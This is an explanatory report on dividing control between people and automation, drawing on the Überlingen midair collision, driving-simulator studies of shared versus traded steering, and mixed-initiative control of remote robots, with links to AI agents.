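# Clear roles or shared control in human oversight of AI planning and action

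## Levels of planning and ways to divide authority over them

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system and can correct or stop it. Many AI systems now also plan and act, including systems that drive cars and AI agents that do office work by carrying out a series of actions with software tools. Someone must then decide which choices belong to the person, which belong to the machine, and who prevails when they disagree. Aviation had to settle the last of these questions after a midair collision over southern Germany.

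On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near the town of Überlingen. Both carried TCAS, a device that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision is close, issues a command to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute. A controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS told them to climb, while the Boeing's told its crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the command to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided about 35 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people aboard.

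The rules on whether pilots should obey the advisory or the controller contradicted one another. Training guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, favoured the advisory, but ICAO's flight procedures left the choice to the pilot's best judgement. ICAO then tightened those procedures, as recorded in its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). Under the present rule, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who hears of the advisory must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports "clear of conflict".

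### Three levels of planning

The contradictory commands concerned one movement of the control column. Nobody disputed the Tupolev's destination, Barcelona, or its route. A person can control one kind of decision and have no part in another, so asking who controls a machine makes little sense without specifying which decisions.

Research on driving separates three levels of planning. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports that scholars of automated cars describe human control in terms that go back to the psychologist John Michon. Strategic planning means choosing the goal and the limits on how a person or machine may pursue it. Tactical planning means choosing the steps, their order and who does them. Operational planning means choosing the exact next action within a step.

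A traveller might ask an AI agent to book a trip to Lisbon. The strategic decisions are to attend a two-day meeting there, spend no more than 600 euros and avoid overnight flights. The tactical plan is to look for flights before hotels, since the flight times determine the number of nights, and to have the agent search and the traveller enter the card details. The operational plan is to open one airline's page, select the 9.40 departure and press "pay".

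The boundaries between levels depend on what counts as a single step. Choosing the 9.40 flight is one action within "book a flight", but someone organising a whole conference might treat "book a flight" as a single action. A decision's level is also a poor guide to its stakes. Pressing "pay" on a non-refundable ticket is a decision at the lowest level, but it is the one the traveller cannot undo.

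Military writers use the same words in a different order. They place the operational level, which covers the campaign, above the tactical level, which covers the fighting within it. The rest of this report follows the order used for driving, with tactical planning in the middle and operational planning at the bottom, even where writers in other fields use other labels.

### Sharing, trading and supervising

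Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank named the two basic ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer in 1978. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes their definitions. The person and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. Each transfer of control between them is a handover.

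"Shared control" has since become a loose label for almost any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and a person still matters. De Winter and colleagues favour a narrower use, in which the person and the automation act together, moment by moment, on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. This definition excludes warnings and decision aids, because the machine only suggests and the person decides and acts. It also excludes the computers that keep an unstable military aircraft flyable, because no pilot could do that part of the work.

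Shared control has two main forms. In haptic shared control, the machine applies a force to the wheel or stick that the person is holding, so a driver feels its guidance through the hands. In the blended form, software combines the person's and the machine's inputs before they reach the vehicle, with no physical link between the two. Some researchers also use "sharing" to describe a person and machine working out a plan together, and this wider sense is the one that matters for AI agents. Researchers still disagree about whether sharing or trading control serves drivers better.

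In supervisory control, the machine takes its turn running the process while the person checks on it from time to time, adjusts it and occasionally takes over. De Winter and colleagues treat this as a normal part of traded control and trace several well-known problems to it, including operators losing track of the situation or the machine's mode and then having to act at short notice.

An arrangement has mixed initiative when either the person or the machine may start a change of plan or of control. For example, a driver may switch on the automation with a button, or a car may brake by itself before an impact, overriding the driver. An automated car might also change mode at a certain place on the map, or after its sensors detect that the driver is distracted. The arrangement still needs a rule for who prevails if one party objects to a change the other has started.

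A single task can combine several of these arrangements. A driver who uses both steering assistance and adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead, shares control of the steering with the car and trades control of the speed. The arrangement can also differ between levels of planning. Our traveller might set the budget alone (strategic), share control of the itinerary by editing it alongside the agent (tactical), and leave every click to the agent (operational).

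Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The traveller can therefore leave the clicks to the agent and still control the trip, as long as the agent cannot exceed the budget limit. If the agent can overspend with one click, the traveller loses control of the budget too.

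### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

Engineers and lawyers often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use these phrases to mean very different things. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them causally, by what would happen if the person were removed. If no decision could be made, the person is a participant, which the paper compares to a gate. If the machine would still decide, but the person could have blocked or changed the result, the person's role is corrective, like a switch.

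A booking agent that waits for approval makes the traveller a participant, while one that books after ten minutes unless the traveller objects leaves only a corrective role. The two arrangements are one step apart on a widely used scale of automation levels. Yet if the traveller falls asleep, the first agent buys no ticket and the second buys one the traveller may not want. Later schemes classify such arrangements differently, and one names five roles for the user of an AI agent.

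According to Baum and Laux, an overseer must be ready and able to monitor the system consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. By this standard, someone who approves every booking without reading it participates in the process but does not oversee it. An overseer can also make corrections outside real time, by reviewing past decisions and changing how the system makes later ones, or by setting limits beforehand and revising them based on how it behaves. Setting such limits is strategic planning in the terms used above, so one act can be part of both the plan and its oversight.

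One person often holds several of these roles at once. In Baum and Laux's example, the driver of a car must confirm each lane change, which makes the driver a participant. The car picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, which makes the driver's role corrective. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to correct it, though the driver may have adjusted the brakes' sensitivity in advance.

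Taking part in the process keeps an overseer engaged and familiar with it, but can reduce the critical distance that oversight needs. It also makes conflicts of interest and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) more likely. Baum and Laux suggest that an organisation add a second, independent overseer at another layer, for example to look for patterns across many decisions, or that designers have the system show when the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They concede that neither remedy removes the tension. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much distance a person loses.

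On the night shift in Zurich, one controller held both the planning post, which compared flight data against the radar picture to spot conflicts early, and the executive post, which handled the aircraft directly. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The BFU concluded that the controller could have seen the conflict in time by doing the planner's work properly, but a delayed Airbus on another screen left no time for it. Nobody else was there to catch the mistake. Overload explains much of this, and it is hard to say how much a lack of critical distance contributed.

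Authority matters as well as distance. The Tupolev's copilot rightly questioned the descent twice, but had no official function on that flight, and the pilots flying the aircraft continued down. The source of an overseer's information also matters. A traveller who sees only the three flights the agent listed cannot object that it missed a cheaper fourth. Baum and Laux warn that an overseer who has learned to see risks through the system's own output will find it harder to notice when that output is wrong.

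### Conflict and error

*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) defines human-AI conflict as a difference between the operator and the AI in observation, interpretation or action. It defines AI broadly to include any control system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator. Typically, the two parties observe different things, so they interpret the situation differently and act against each other. For example, when a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, the driver sees a clear road but the car's sensors register a blocked one, and their actions conflict as a result. A conflict can also begin with a difference in interpretation or action.

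An error is a departure from what is true or right. A conflict is a departure of the two parties from each other. Wen's formula for observations makes the difference plain. Let $x_N$ be the normal reading of some quantity. The AI's reading is $x_A = x_N + f_S + f_C$, where $f_S$ stands for a sensor fault and $f_C$ for a cyberattack. The person's reading is $x_H = x_N + f_H + f_I$, with $f_H$ for human error and $f_I$ for sabotage. Subtracting one from the other gives

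$$x_A - x_H = f_S + f_C - f_H - f_I.$$

Suppose a tank holds 50 litres, but the sensor reads 55 and the operator misreads a gauge as 55. The two readings agree, so there is no conflict, even though both are wrong. If only the sensor is wrong, the readings conflict, but the size of the conflict does not show which one to believe.

The formula attributes every difference in observation to a fault, a mistake or an attack, but people and machines can also disagree when both are working properly. A traveller and an agent may read the same list of flights and choose differently because the traveller cares more about sleep than money. Wen allows for this by letting conflict start at the interpretation, where the formula does not apply. The paper then converts the size of a difference into a risk score, but it assumes the curves rather than fitting them to data, so the score is of little use for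 comparing real cases.

At Überlingen, an error and a conflict of instructions occurred a few seconds apart. The error was that the controller's instruction to descend came too late to keep the aircraft properly separated. That instruction conflicted with no other until TCAS told the crew to climb. The controller then added to the conflict with another error, telling the crew to expect the other aircraft at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on their left.

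A conflict for control arises when a person and a machine each try to direct the same decision in incompatible ways. Disagreement alone does not create one. A traveller who dislikes the agent's suggestion and books another flight disagrees with the agent, but the two are not competing to make the decision. Oversight requires some disagreement, since an overseer who always accepts the machine's judgement cannot correct its mistakes.

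### The claim under test

The claim is that shared control produces conflicts that clearly assigned roles avoid. Assigning roles means giving each kind of decision to either the person or the machine, with a rule for who prevails if they disagree. Shared control can include such a rule too, as when a driver and a machine steer together but the driver prevails in a conflict. A fair test therefore has to specify which decisions the parties share and what rule, if any, settles disputes.

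Überlingen supports the claim less than it seems to. The controller and TCAS only issued commands, and the pilots alone moved the controls, so in the narrow sense nobody shared control of the aircraft. The crew lacked a consistent rule for which command to follow. Commands can still conflict under the new rule. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments two months after the crash, explains that a controller may not know of a TCAS advisory and may therefore contradict it. The devices in the two aircraft also coordinate, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend, so a crew that does the opposite defeats the manoeuvre for both. The rule settles the conflict in advance in favour of TCAS, which has better information than the controller during those few seconds.

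The best evidence for the claim would come from having the same people do the same task with the same machine, changing only the division of authority. If the claim is right, clear roles should lead to fewer or shorter conflicts, with results at least as safe and as good. Counting conflicts is not enough, because a person who has stopped paying attention won't object to the machine's choices. If the clear-role version also gives people more time, better information or a better screen, those changes may explain any improvement.

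Evidence would count against the claim if it showed that sharing let each party catch the other's mistakes with little friction, or that clear roles only moved the conflict to the handover or left some tasks to nobody. In the Zurich control room, clear role boundaries contributed to such a gap. Assistants there told investigators that they refrained from judging how controllers handled traffic, because some controllers saw that as overstepping. The BFU also found that two specialists on hand for technical work that night assumed that looking after the controller was not their responsibility.

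People may also fail to follow a clear rule. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski) reports on a study of nine million flight hours that classified only 38% of resolution advisories as "followed". In 58% of cases the crew did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, puts the share flown the opposite way at 34%. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, though crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

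Radar tracks show what an aircraft did but not why, so these figures combine slow or clumsy responses with deliberate refusals. They also give no comparison with the years before the rule changed. Manuals may be partly to blame. *SIB 2013-11R1*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), warns that crews could read certain manuals as permission to disregard an advisory when they think they can see the other aircraft. *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes the opposite error, in which crews ignored a controller's instructions after only a traffic alert, when they still had to follow them.

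## Sharing or trading the steering of a car

Steering allows a fairer test of the claim than the Überlingen collision because researchers can use a simulator to change only how the driver and the automation divide control. In 2022, de Winter and colleagues could point to 129 experiments on how quickly drivers retake control from an automated car, but to only a few articles that compared sharing control with trading it.

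### Two ways to combine steering commands

In haptic shared control, the driver and an electric motor both turn the steering wheel. Cars on sale already have a simple version in hands-on lane-keeping assistance, which nudges the wheel towards the middle of the lane. The wheel responds to the sum of the two torques, or twisting forces. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, models the steering as

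$$T_H + T_A = J\ddot{\theta} + B\dot{\theta} + K\theta,$$

where $T_H$ is the driver's torque, $T_A$ is the automation's and $\theta$ is the angle of the wheel. The constants $J$, $B$ and $K$ describe the inertia, damping and stiffness of the steering. If the driver pushes left with 2 newton-metres and the motor pushes right with 2, the torques cancel and a centred wheel stays where it is.

The driver can feel that stalemate and respond to it. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues explain in *Who's the Boss?* (2020) that drivers override the motor by gripping harder and tensing their muscles, and yield to it by relaxing with their hands still on the wheel. Drivers keep final control only if the designers limit the motor's torque to a level a person can resist.

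Van Dintel's controller has four settings. One is the path the automation tries to follow. The other three set what share of the torque needed for that path comes from the motor, how hard the motor corrects deviations, and how stiffly the wheel resists being moved away. What the driver feels therefore depends on a path the software has chosen.

Input blending needs a car with steer-by-wire, in which no mechanical link joins the steering wheel to the road wheels, so the driver turns the steering wheel alone and a computer does the mixing. Li, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, use a weighted sum. If the two weights add up to one, it is

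$$u = (1-a)\,u_{\text{human}} + a\,u_{\text{machine}},$$

where $u$ is the steering angle that the car carries out and $a$ is the machine's share of the authority. At $a = 0$ the driver steers alone, and at $a = 1$ the driver's input has no effect.

Suppose a box is lying in the road. The driver steers 10 degrees left to pass it and the machine steers 10 degrees right. Counting left as positive, equal weights give

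$$u = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 0,$$

so the car drives straight at the box. Either command alone would have avoided it. Giving the driver more weight helps only partly. With $a = 0.2$ the car turns 6 degrees left, which may or may not be enough.

A driver who knew the formula could compensate. If the machine steered 10 degrees right and the weights were equal, the driver would have to steer 30 degrees left to get 10 degrees left, since half of 30 minus half of 10 is 10. Li and colleagues assume in their model that the driver has learned the machine's rule through practice, but applying it in a sudden emergency would be difficult. Blending also removes the force that would have let the driver feel the machine steering the other way. Li and colleagues consider this a possible advantage, because drivers have found the forces of haptic shared control uncomfortable.

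### The case for sharing and the case for trading

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink spent ten years debating the two arrangements in front of their students before they wrote the argument down. De Winter opens with six pitfalls that arise when a person supervises automation and occasionally has to take over:

- **Loss of awareness.** The supervisor loses track of the traffic, or of which mode the automation is in.
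- **Deskilling.** Manual skills fade for lack of practice.
- **Unbalanced workload.** Long stretches with little to do end in a sudden emergency.
- **Behavioural adaptation.** People spend the safety gain on something else, as ships' crews did when they got radar and sailed faster.
- **Misuse.** People rely on the automation where they shouldn't.
- **Disuse.** People leave it switched off where it would help.

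The evidence for these is uneven. The studies linking deskilling to automation are only correlational, though the link is plausible. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people who hadn't practised a tracking task for a year or two regained their old level in about 15 minutes.

Abbink accepts all six and blames them on trading rather than on automation. A driver who constantly feels the machine's forces and has to keep steering stays involved and learns where the machine is weak. Abbink compares this with riding a horse, where rider and horse learn about each other through pushes and pulls. Abbink argues that trading works in aviation because airlines select and train their pilots, put two in a cockpit and usually give them far more time to react than a driver has.

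De Winter replies that horse riding is difficult and dangerous, and that sharing has pitfalls of its own.

| Pitfall | Abbink's case for sharing | De Winter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of awareness | Drivers feel what the automation is doing | The forces can be too faint to show whether it is on |
| Deskilling | Drivers keep practising | Physical guidance can hamper the learning of movements |
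| Unbalanced workload | The load stays steady | Reminders to hold the wheel add to the load of manual driving |
| Behavioural adaptation | It still occurs, but designers can counter it | Drivers averaged 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 km/h without |
| Misuse | Drivers cannot let go and do something else | Fatal crashes from over-reliance are rare and have other causes too |
| Disuse | Continuous forces avoid the false alarms of on-off warnings | Opposing forces annoy drivers, who then switch the system off |

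Much of this table is conjecture on both sides. Nobody has measured whether years of shared steering preserve a driver's skill better than years of supervising. Petermeijer adds that a driver with both hands on the wheel may still be thinking about something else.

Abbink cites a 2008 experiment in which a sensor failed silently just before a curve. Every driver who had been supervising the automation left the road, while drivers using haptic shared control stayed in their lane. De Winter accepts the result but doubts that it matters much, since it requires a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment and a driver who does not know the system's limits. In ordinary driving, the gains from sharing are small. On a narrow road, it reduced drivers' average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, and automation already keeps to the lane better than people do.

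De Winter's best numbers come from emergencies. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, tested automation that could steer a simulated car round a pedestrian. With the driver's steering wheel disconnected, working automation avoided every collision. With shared steering, some drivers still hit the pedestrian, because the manoeuvre also needed the right input from them. When the researchers made the automation steer into oncoming traffic, disconnecting the wheel gave worse results than shared steering, because drivers had no way to resist.

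De Winter combines these results by assuming that automation works in 99% of emergencies and steers into traffic in the other 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, trading would then lead to 10 collisions, sharing with strong guidance to 55, and sharing with weak guidance to 228. Trading would still lead to the fewest collisions if the automation worked only 75% of the time. The calculation helps correct the impression left by the silent failure before the curve, but it covers only two kinds of behaviour. It leaves out false alarms, in which a car swerves for a pedestrian who isn't there, and automation that does nothing. The experiment also tested automation that does nothing, and trading again did worse.

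Abbink would exclude emergency systems from the comparison because they act when a person is already too slow, whereas shared control concerns tasks that either party could do alone. De Winter says this removes a counterexample by definition. The exclusion follows from the narrow meaning of sharing, but it also leaves out the cases in which the driver's contribution does the most harm.

Abbink recommends sharing control for as long as the driver is responsible when the automation fails and must be able to intervene at any time. Once a manufacturer trusts its system enough to accept that responsibility, Abbink would also trade control.

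Petermeijer proposes the complexity of the surroundings as common ground between sharing and trading control. On a motorway, a car can often predict that it will need help and give the driver plenty of notice, so trading works well. In busier traffic, the car can't tell how much notice it will be able to give, but a driver who shares control is already steering and can correct it at once. In the most complex settings, such as a crowded city centre, even shared control has to be switched off. Petermeijer illustrates this with a curve for each arrangement and calls the curves hypothetical. The curves would move as the automation improved, and trading would suit more kinds of road.

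Petermeijer expects imperfect automation to annoy drivers under either arrangement, and cites a test-track comparison published in 2022. In the test, the automation steered a real car close past a parked one. With trading, taking over switched the automation off. With sharing, drivers could correct the path and keep the automation on, but had to push against the wheel. They preferred sharing in those conditions.

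### Handing the steering back

Handovers matter most in cars with Level 3 automation, as defined by the engineering standards body SAE. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver can do something else until the car signals them to take over. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road throughout. Most driving automation now on sale is Level 2, according to George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*.

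After a request to take over, a driver has to look up, work out what is happening and choose a response, get hands and feet back into position, and then steer or brake. Earlier work that van Dintel reviews suggests that seven seconds is enough to do this safely. With less notice, drivers react faster but drive worse and check their mirrors less. One study found that steering could take up to 40 seconds to settle after the driver took back control.

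Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *SAE Level-3 Automation*, compared two ways of ending a stretch of automated driving (van Dintel's thesis describes the experiment in full). Thirty people sat in a moving simulator on a three-lane motorway at 100 km/h and played *Angry Birds* on a touchscreen while the car drove itself. Every minute or two, a stationary car appeared in their lane, and a beep and a flashing icon signalled them to take over, with either five or seven seconds to respond. With traded control, the automation gave up control completely as soon as the driver intervened, while with haptic shared control it switched to a weaker setting and helped with the lane change. Each driver took over ten times with each method, for a total of 600 take-overs.

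Drivers who shared the steering with the machine turned out of the blocked lane earlier, with less sideways acceleration and a steadier path, but they also passed closer to the stationary car. Reaction times did not differ overall. With five seconds' notice, they averaged 1.98 seconds for sharing and 2.07 for trading; with seven seconds' notice, they averaged 2.69 and 2.55. A questionnaire on usefulness and satisfaction showed no significant difference.

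Drivers reacted too late and hit the car in four of the traded take-overs and one of the shared ones. With 300 take-overs in each arrangement, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The thesis replaces each of those five runs with the average of the same driver's other runs, so its figures for safety margins cover only runs without a crash. A logging error weakens the comparison further. In 45 of the 150 traded take-overs that should have allowed seven seconds, the warning came two seconds late, and van Dintel counted them with the five-second ones.

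In the thesis, conflict is measured as the torque that driver and motor apply in opposite directions. It was significantly higher when drivers had five seconds than when they had seven, which van Dintel attributes to the decision to make every lane change the machine planned last four seconds. A driver who needed two of the five seconds to react had only three left, or about 83 metres at 100 km/h, while the machine's lane change would take about 111 metres. The driver turned more sharply, and the motor pulled back towards its gentler path. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2020), in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, therefore conclude that sharing control slightly hindered drivers from taking their preferred path.

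Traded control produced no torque conflicts, but only because the motor had stopped steering, so the result agrees with the claim under test only trivially. Every take-over in both arrangements also began with a handover and its usual problems, so the experiment does not compare sharing with trading from start to finish. The same thirty people drove under both arrangements, and each time they had been playing a game while the car drove. The arrangements differed in whether the machine kept helping after the handover.

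### When driver and machine intend different things

George and colleagues studied an earlier disagreement, one that arose while the automation was still steering. Twenty-four drivers, most of them students or academics, wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. The car held its speed at 50 km/h, and the drivers controlled only the steering. Once in every automated run, the car headed into the side of a motorcycle without warning. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation might fail and that they must step in if it did.

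The shared mode let both parties apply torque continuously. In the traded mode, a push of more than 0.2 newton-metres switched off the automation's steering, which returned gradually after the driver had stopped pushing for one second. Drivers reacted to the failure much later in the traded mode, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also came closer in time to hitting the motorcycle and used a higher peak force. The measurement may explain part of the gap in reaction time, because the researchers timed the response from the start of opposing torques in the shared mode and from the change of authority in the traded mode.

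The amount of conflict over a whole run did not differ detectably between the modes. George and colleagues had expected less conflict with sharing, while the claim under test implies more. Twenty-four drivers are too few to show that the two modes are equal, but the result shows that trading need not eliminate conflict. In this version of trading, the automation resumed steering by itself, so a driver who relaxed for a moment could soon be pushing against it again. No signal announced the change, either. A traded system that waited for the driver to press a button might have worked better.

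After each run, drivers rated how far they felt the vehicle had understood their intentions, and they gave lower ratings when there was more conflict in the steering. The automation followed a pre-recorded path and never adapted to anyone, so drivers were in effect rating how well that path matched their own. They also tended to feel more in control with sharing than with trading, and to trust it more, though George and colleagues treat those comparisons as exploratory. One driver felt less responsible when the shared steering forced certain moves, and another felt less responsible when the traded mode left nothing to do.

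George's drivers were always better placed than the machine to steer correctly at the decisive moment, which favours any arrangement that makes correcting the machine easy. In the emergency-steering experiment with working automation, the machine was better placed, and letting the driver share the steering caused collisions. *Who's the Boss?* is valuable because it tests both situations with the same people. Eleven drivers steered round ten obstacles on each run. Two obstacles were invisible to the driver and two others were invisible to the automation, and nobody knew in advance which ones.

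Bhardwaj and colleagues compared three arrangements. In "Autopilot", the driver switched the automation on and off with a button. In "Active Safety", the automation took over by itself when it predicted a collision. The third was haptic shared control. The two arrangements with clear roles each did worst when the party in charge missed an obstacle, meaning the automation in Autopilot and the driver in Active Safety. Haptic shared control gave the best overall results.

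Compared with a driver or a machine working alone, the combinations hit fewer obstacles when only one party could detect them, but occasionally hit obstacles that both could detect. The obstacles stood on the centreline of the road, with room to pass on either side, so the driver could have steered left while the machine steered right, as with the box in the road. An awkward switch of control could also have caused these collisions.

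### Whether better knowledge of the driver's intention would end the conflict

Van Dintel's fixed four-second lane change suggests that the system had too little information about its driver. A system that detected the driver turning sharply could have planned a sharper lane change and helped the driver make it. Other work supports adapting the plan to the driver. *Who's the Boss?* used automation that replanned its path every 0.3 seconds from the current angle of the steering wheel, so that it would move towards what the driver was doing. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications* concludes that including a model of the driver reduces conflicts at the steering wheel, but notes that researchers had tested few of these systems in real vehicles.

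Drivers are hard to predict even in a simple manoeuvre. *How simulators are solving the challenge of control handovers* (De Vries, 2021) describes simulator research in which lane changes varied a great deal, both between drivers and between attempts by the same driver. Two lane changes could take equally long but involve completely different steering. The researchers therefore suggested that automation should plan its path from how the driver is steering rather than from an expected duration. De Winter objects that no such prediction will ever be perfect, so some conflicts will remain.

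Schneider, Varga and Hohmann (2025), in *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning*, place the source of the conflict above the level of steering. Most work on shared control assumes that person and machine already agree on the path, such as the middle of the lane, and only combines their efforts to follow it. That assumption fails with the box in the road. In this report's terms, whether to pass on the left or the right is a tactical decision, and the angle of the wheel is an operational one. The conflict shows up in the steering, but averaging the angles, however it is done, can't settle which side to take.

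One solution is for the driver and the car to agree on the tactical decision first. Schneider and colleagues describe an earlier system in which they use a tablet to agree on whether to turn left, turn right or go straight on at a junction. The car then plans and drives the manoeuvre alone, so the two share the choice of direction but cannot conflict over the steering. A tablet is too slow when a decision is needed within three seconds. For this, Schneider and colleagues propose that the machine infer the person's intended path from forces and movements, and that both adjust until their paths agree. Three versions of this method all reached agreement in a simulation of a person and a robot positioning something together, but the researchers have not shown that it would work with real drivers at motorway speed.

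*Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* describes a similar approach for a car. The driver can intervene without switching the automation off, and the system then incorporates the driver's intention into its planned path. The system's designers assume that a separate decision has already been made about how the driver and the automation should interact at any moment, given the traffic and the driver's state.

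That assumption covers the hardest part of the problem. Suppose a driver starts to change lanes and the car detects a motorcycle in the blind spot. Even if the car identifies the driver's intention correctly, it should resist. If it always adopted the driver's path, there would be no conflicts, but it could not catch the driver's mistakes. In George's experiment, the car should have yielded, because the driver had seen a motorcycle that the automation had missed. The torque on the wheel can be the same in both cases, so it does not show whether the driver or the car is wrong.

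So sharing causes some of the conflict, and a poorly informed machine causes the rest. Better prediction can remove pointless conflicts, in which the driver and the machine both steer left but differ in how sharply. A real disagreement needs a rule for who prevails, and shared control can include one. For example, a limit on the motor's torque lets the driver overpower it. Li and colleagues use a detector that monitors the driver's steering for signs of a different intention and automatically changes the weights in the formula, though they have tested it only in simulation. With the box in the road, changing $a$ from 0.5 to 0 would make the car steer the driver's 10 degrees left instead of hitting the box. At that setting, however, the driver has full control and the steering is no longer shared.

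A rule that gives the automation priority over the driver is harder to enforce while the driver is still holding the wheel. Drivers in *Who's the Boss?* were often unwilling to let go. Disconnecting the steering wheel would enforce the rule, but it has a drawback, which Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues measured when the automation steered into oncoming traffic.

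## Remotely operated robots that can take or give back control

A remote operator has no mechanical link to the robot. Software determines whose commands reach the motors, so designers can give priority to the operator or the machine without both pulling on the same steering wheel. Such robots work in places too dangerous for people. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, workers in protective suits drove robots for many hours after brief training. The robots could do some things autonomously, but people drove them entirely by hand for lack of trust in those functions.

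Some robots can switch between operator and software control during a task. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by whether only the operator, only the software, or either one (mixed initiative) may start the switch.

### The 2019 experiments

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, gave a wheeled robot two modes. In manual mode, the operator drove with a joypad while watching a camera feed and a map. In autonomous mode, the operator clicked a point on the map and the robot drove itself there. The operator could change the mode by pressing a button, and a program called a control switcher could change it too. Only one of them drove at a time, so the operator and the machine took turns making the operational decisions. Both could make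 the tactical decision of who should drive.

The switcher compared the robot's speed with an ideal speed, which a route planner calculated from a map without unexpected obstacles or sensor noise. If $s_E$ is the ideal speed towards the destination and $s_R$ the robot's actual speed, the error at time $t$ is $e_t = s_E - s_R$. The switcher then smoothed it:

$$E_t = \alpha e_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}.$$

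With $\alpha = 0.06$, each new reading has little weight, so a short pause does not trigger a switch. The threshold for switching was 0.07 metres per second. A stationary robot has the maximum error, 0.1, so a robot that stops after driving perfectly crosses the threshold after 20 updates. Chiou and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the threshold by replaying earlier drives and finding the values that best matched the moments when people had decided to switch.

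In a pilot test, this rule still switched far too often. The final version used fuzzy logic, which works with overlapping categories such as "medium" and "large" error instead of a single cut-off. It also never switched while the robot was reversing, because a driver who reverses is probably getting out of a tight spot. Otherwise, a large error triggered a switch, whoever was driving. The switcher could detect poor progress, but it did not estimate whether the other party would do better.

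In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. On each run, sensor noise disrupted the autonomous mode twice, and the operator twice had to compare pictures of rotated objects and give this priority over driving. In the second, 12 people drove a real robot through part of a university building to find hazard signs and toy animals that stood for living and dead victims. After each search area, the operator sketched the finds on a floor plan. A box that was missing from the robot's map narrowed one office doorway, and shiny surfaces confused the laser sensor.

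| Robot | Who could switch mode | Average time (seconds) | Switches per run | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Operator only | 418.5 | 10.4 | 43.6 |
| Simulated | Software only | 392.3 | 3.1 | 28.9 |
| Simulated | Either | 374.2 | 13.6 | 33.2 |
| Real | Nobody (manual driving) | 366.3 | none | 38.9 |
| Real | Operator only | 327.9 | 9.1 | 25.9 |
| Real | Either | 349.5 | 15.1 | 29.9 |

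In the simulation, the operator-only figures came from a session the same people had completed seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The other two arrangements are easier to compare because everyone tried both in the later session, in varying order. Runs were 18 seconds faster when either the operator or the software could switch control than when only the software could. This counts against the claim under test, although operators found the software-only arrangement slightly less demanding.

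On average, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in the mixed-initiative runs, and for four participants it made none. It may have helped mainly as a backup. One participant said a neglected robot would "at least" do "something meaningful", and most of the others also trusted the software to take over if needed.

With the real robot, every participant tried all three arrangements, in varying order. Operator-only switching was significantly faster than manual driving. Mixed initiative was between the two in speed and did not differ significantly from either, though this may only be because there were few participants.

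Mixed initiative led to significantly more switching than operator-only control. The software made 3.4 of the 15.1 switches, so operators made about 11.7, or 2.6 more than when they alone could switch. This would be expected if they were undoing some of the software's changes. Several operators said the software restricted their driving or felt intrusive at times. But Chiou and colleagues did not count reversals directly, so the extent of the conflict is uncertain. Runs with more switches by the software also took longer, which could be because conflicts slowed operators down or because slower drivers triggered more switches.

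### Two assumptions that failed

Chiou and colleagues attribute the conflicts over control to two assumptions in the switcher's design. The first is that the operator will accept a switch, whether it gives them control or takes it away. The second is that whoever receives control can fix the problem.

The first assumption failed when operators left the planned route. They were supposed to stop in the middle of each room, but some drove up to a hazard sign to read it. The software still had the middle of the room as its destination, so it registered poor progress and switched to autonomous driving. The operator, who had not finished, switched back. The operator had changed the plan at the tactical level but had no way to tell the software, which led to a conflict over who was driving.

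The box in the doorway tested the second assumption. An operator who struggled to squeeze past it made slow progress, so the software switched to autonomous driving. But the researchers had put the box there because it made autonomous driving difficult, so after the switch the robot would crawl or get stuck. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with software agents, which gain little by passing a decision to someone who lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

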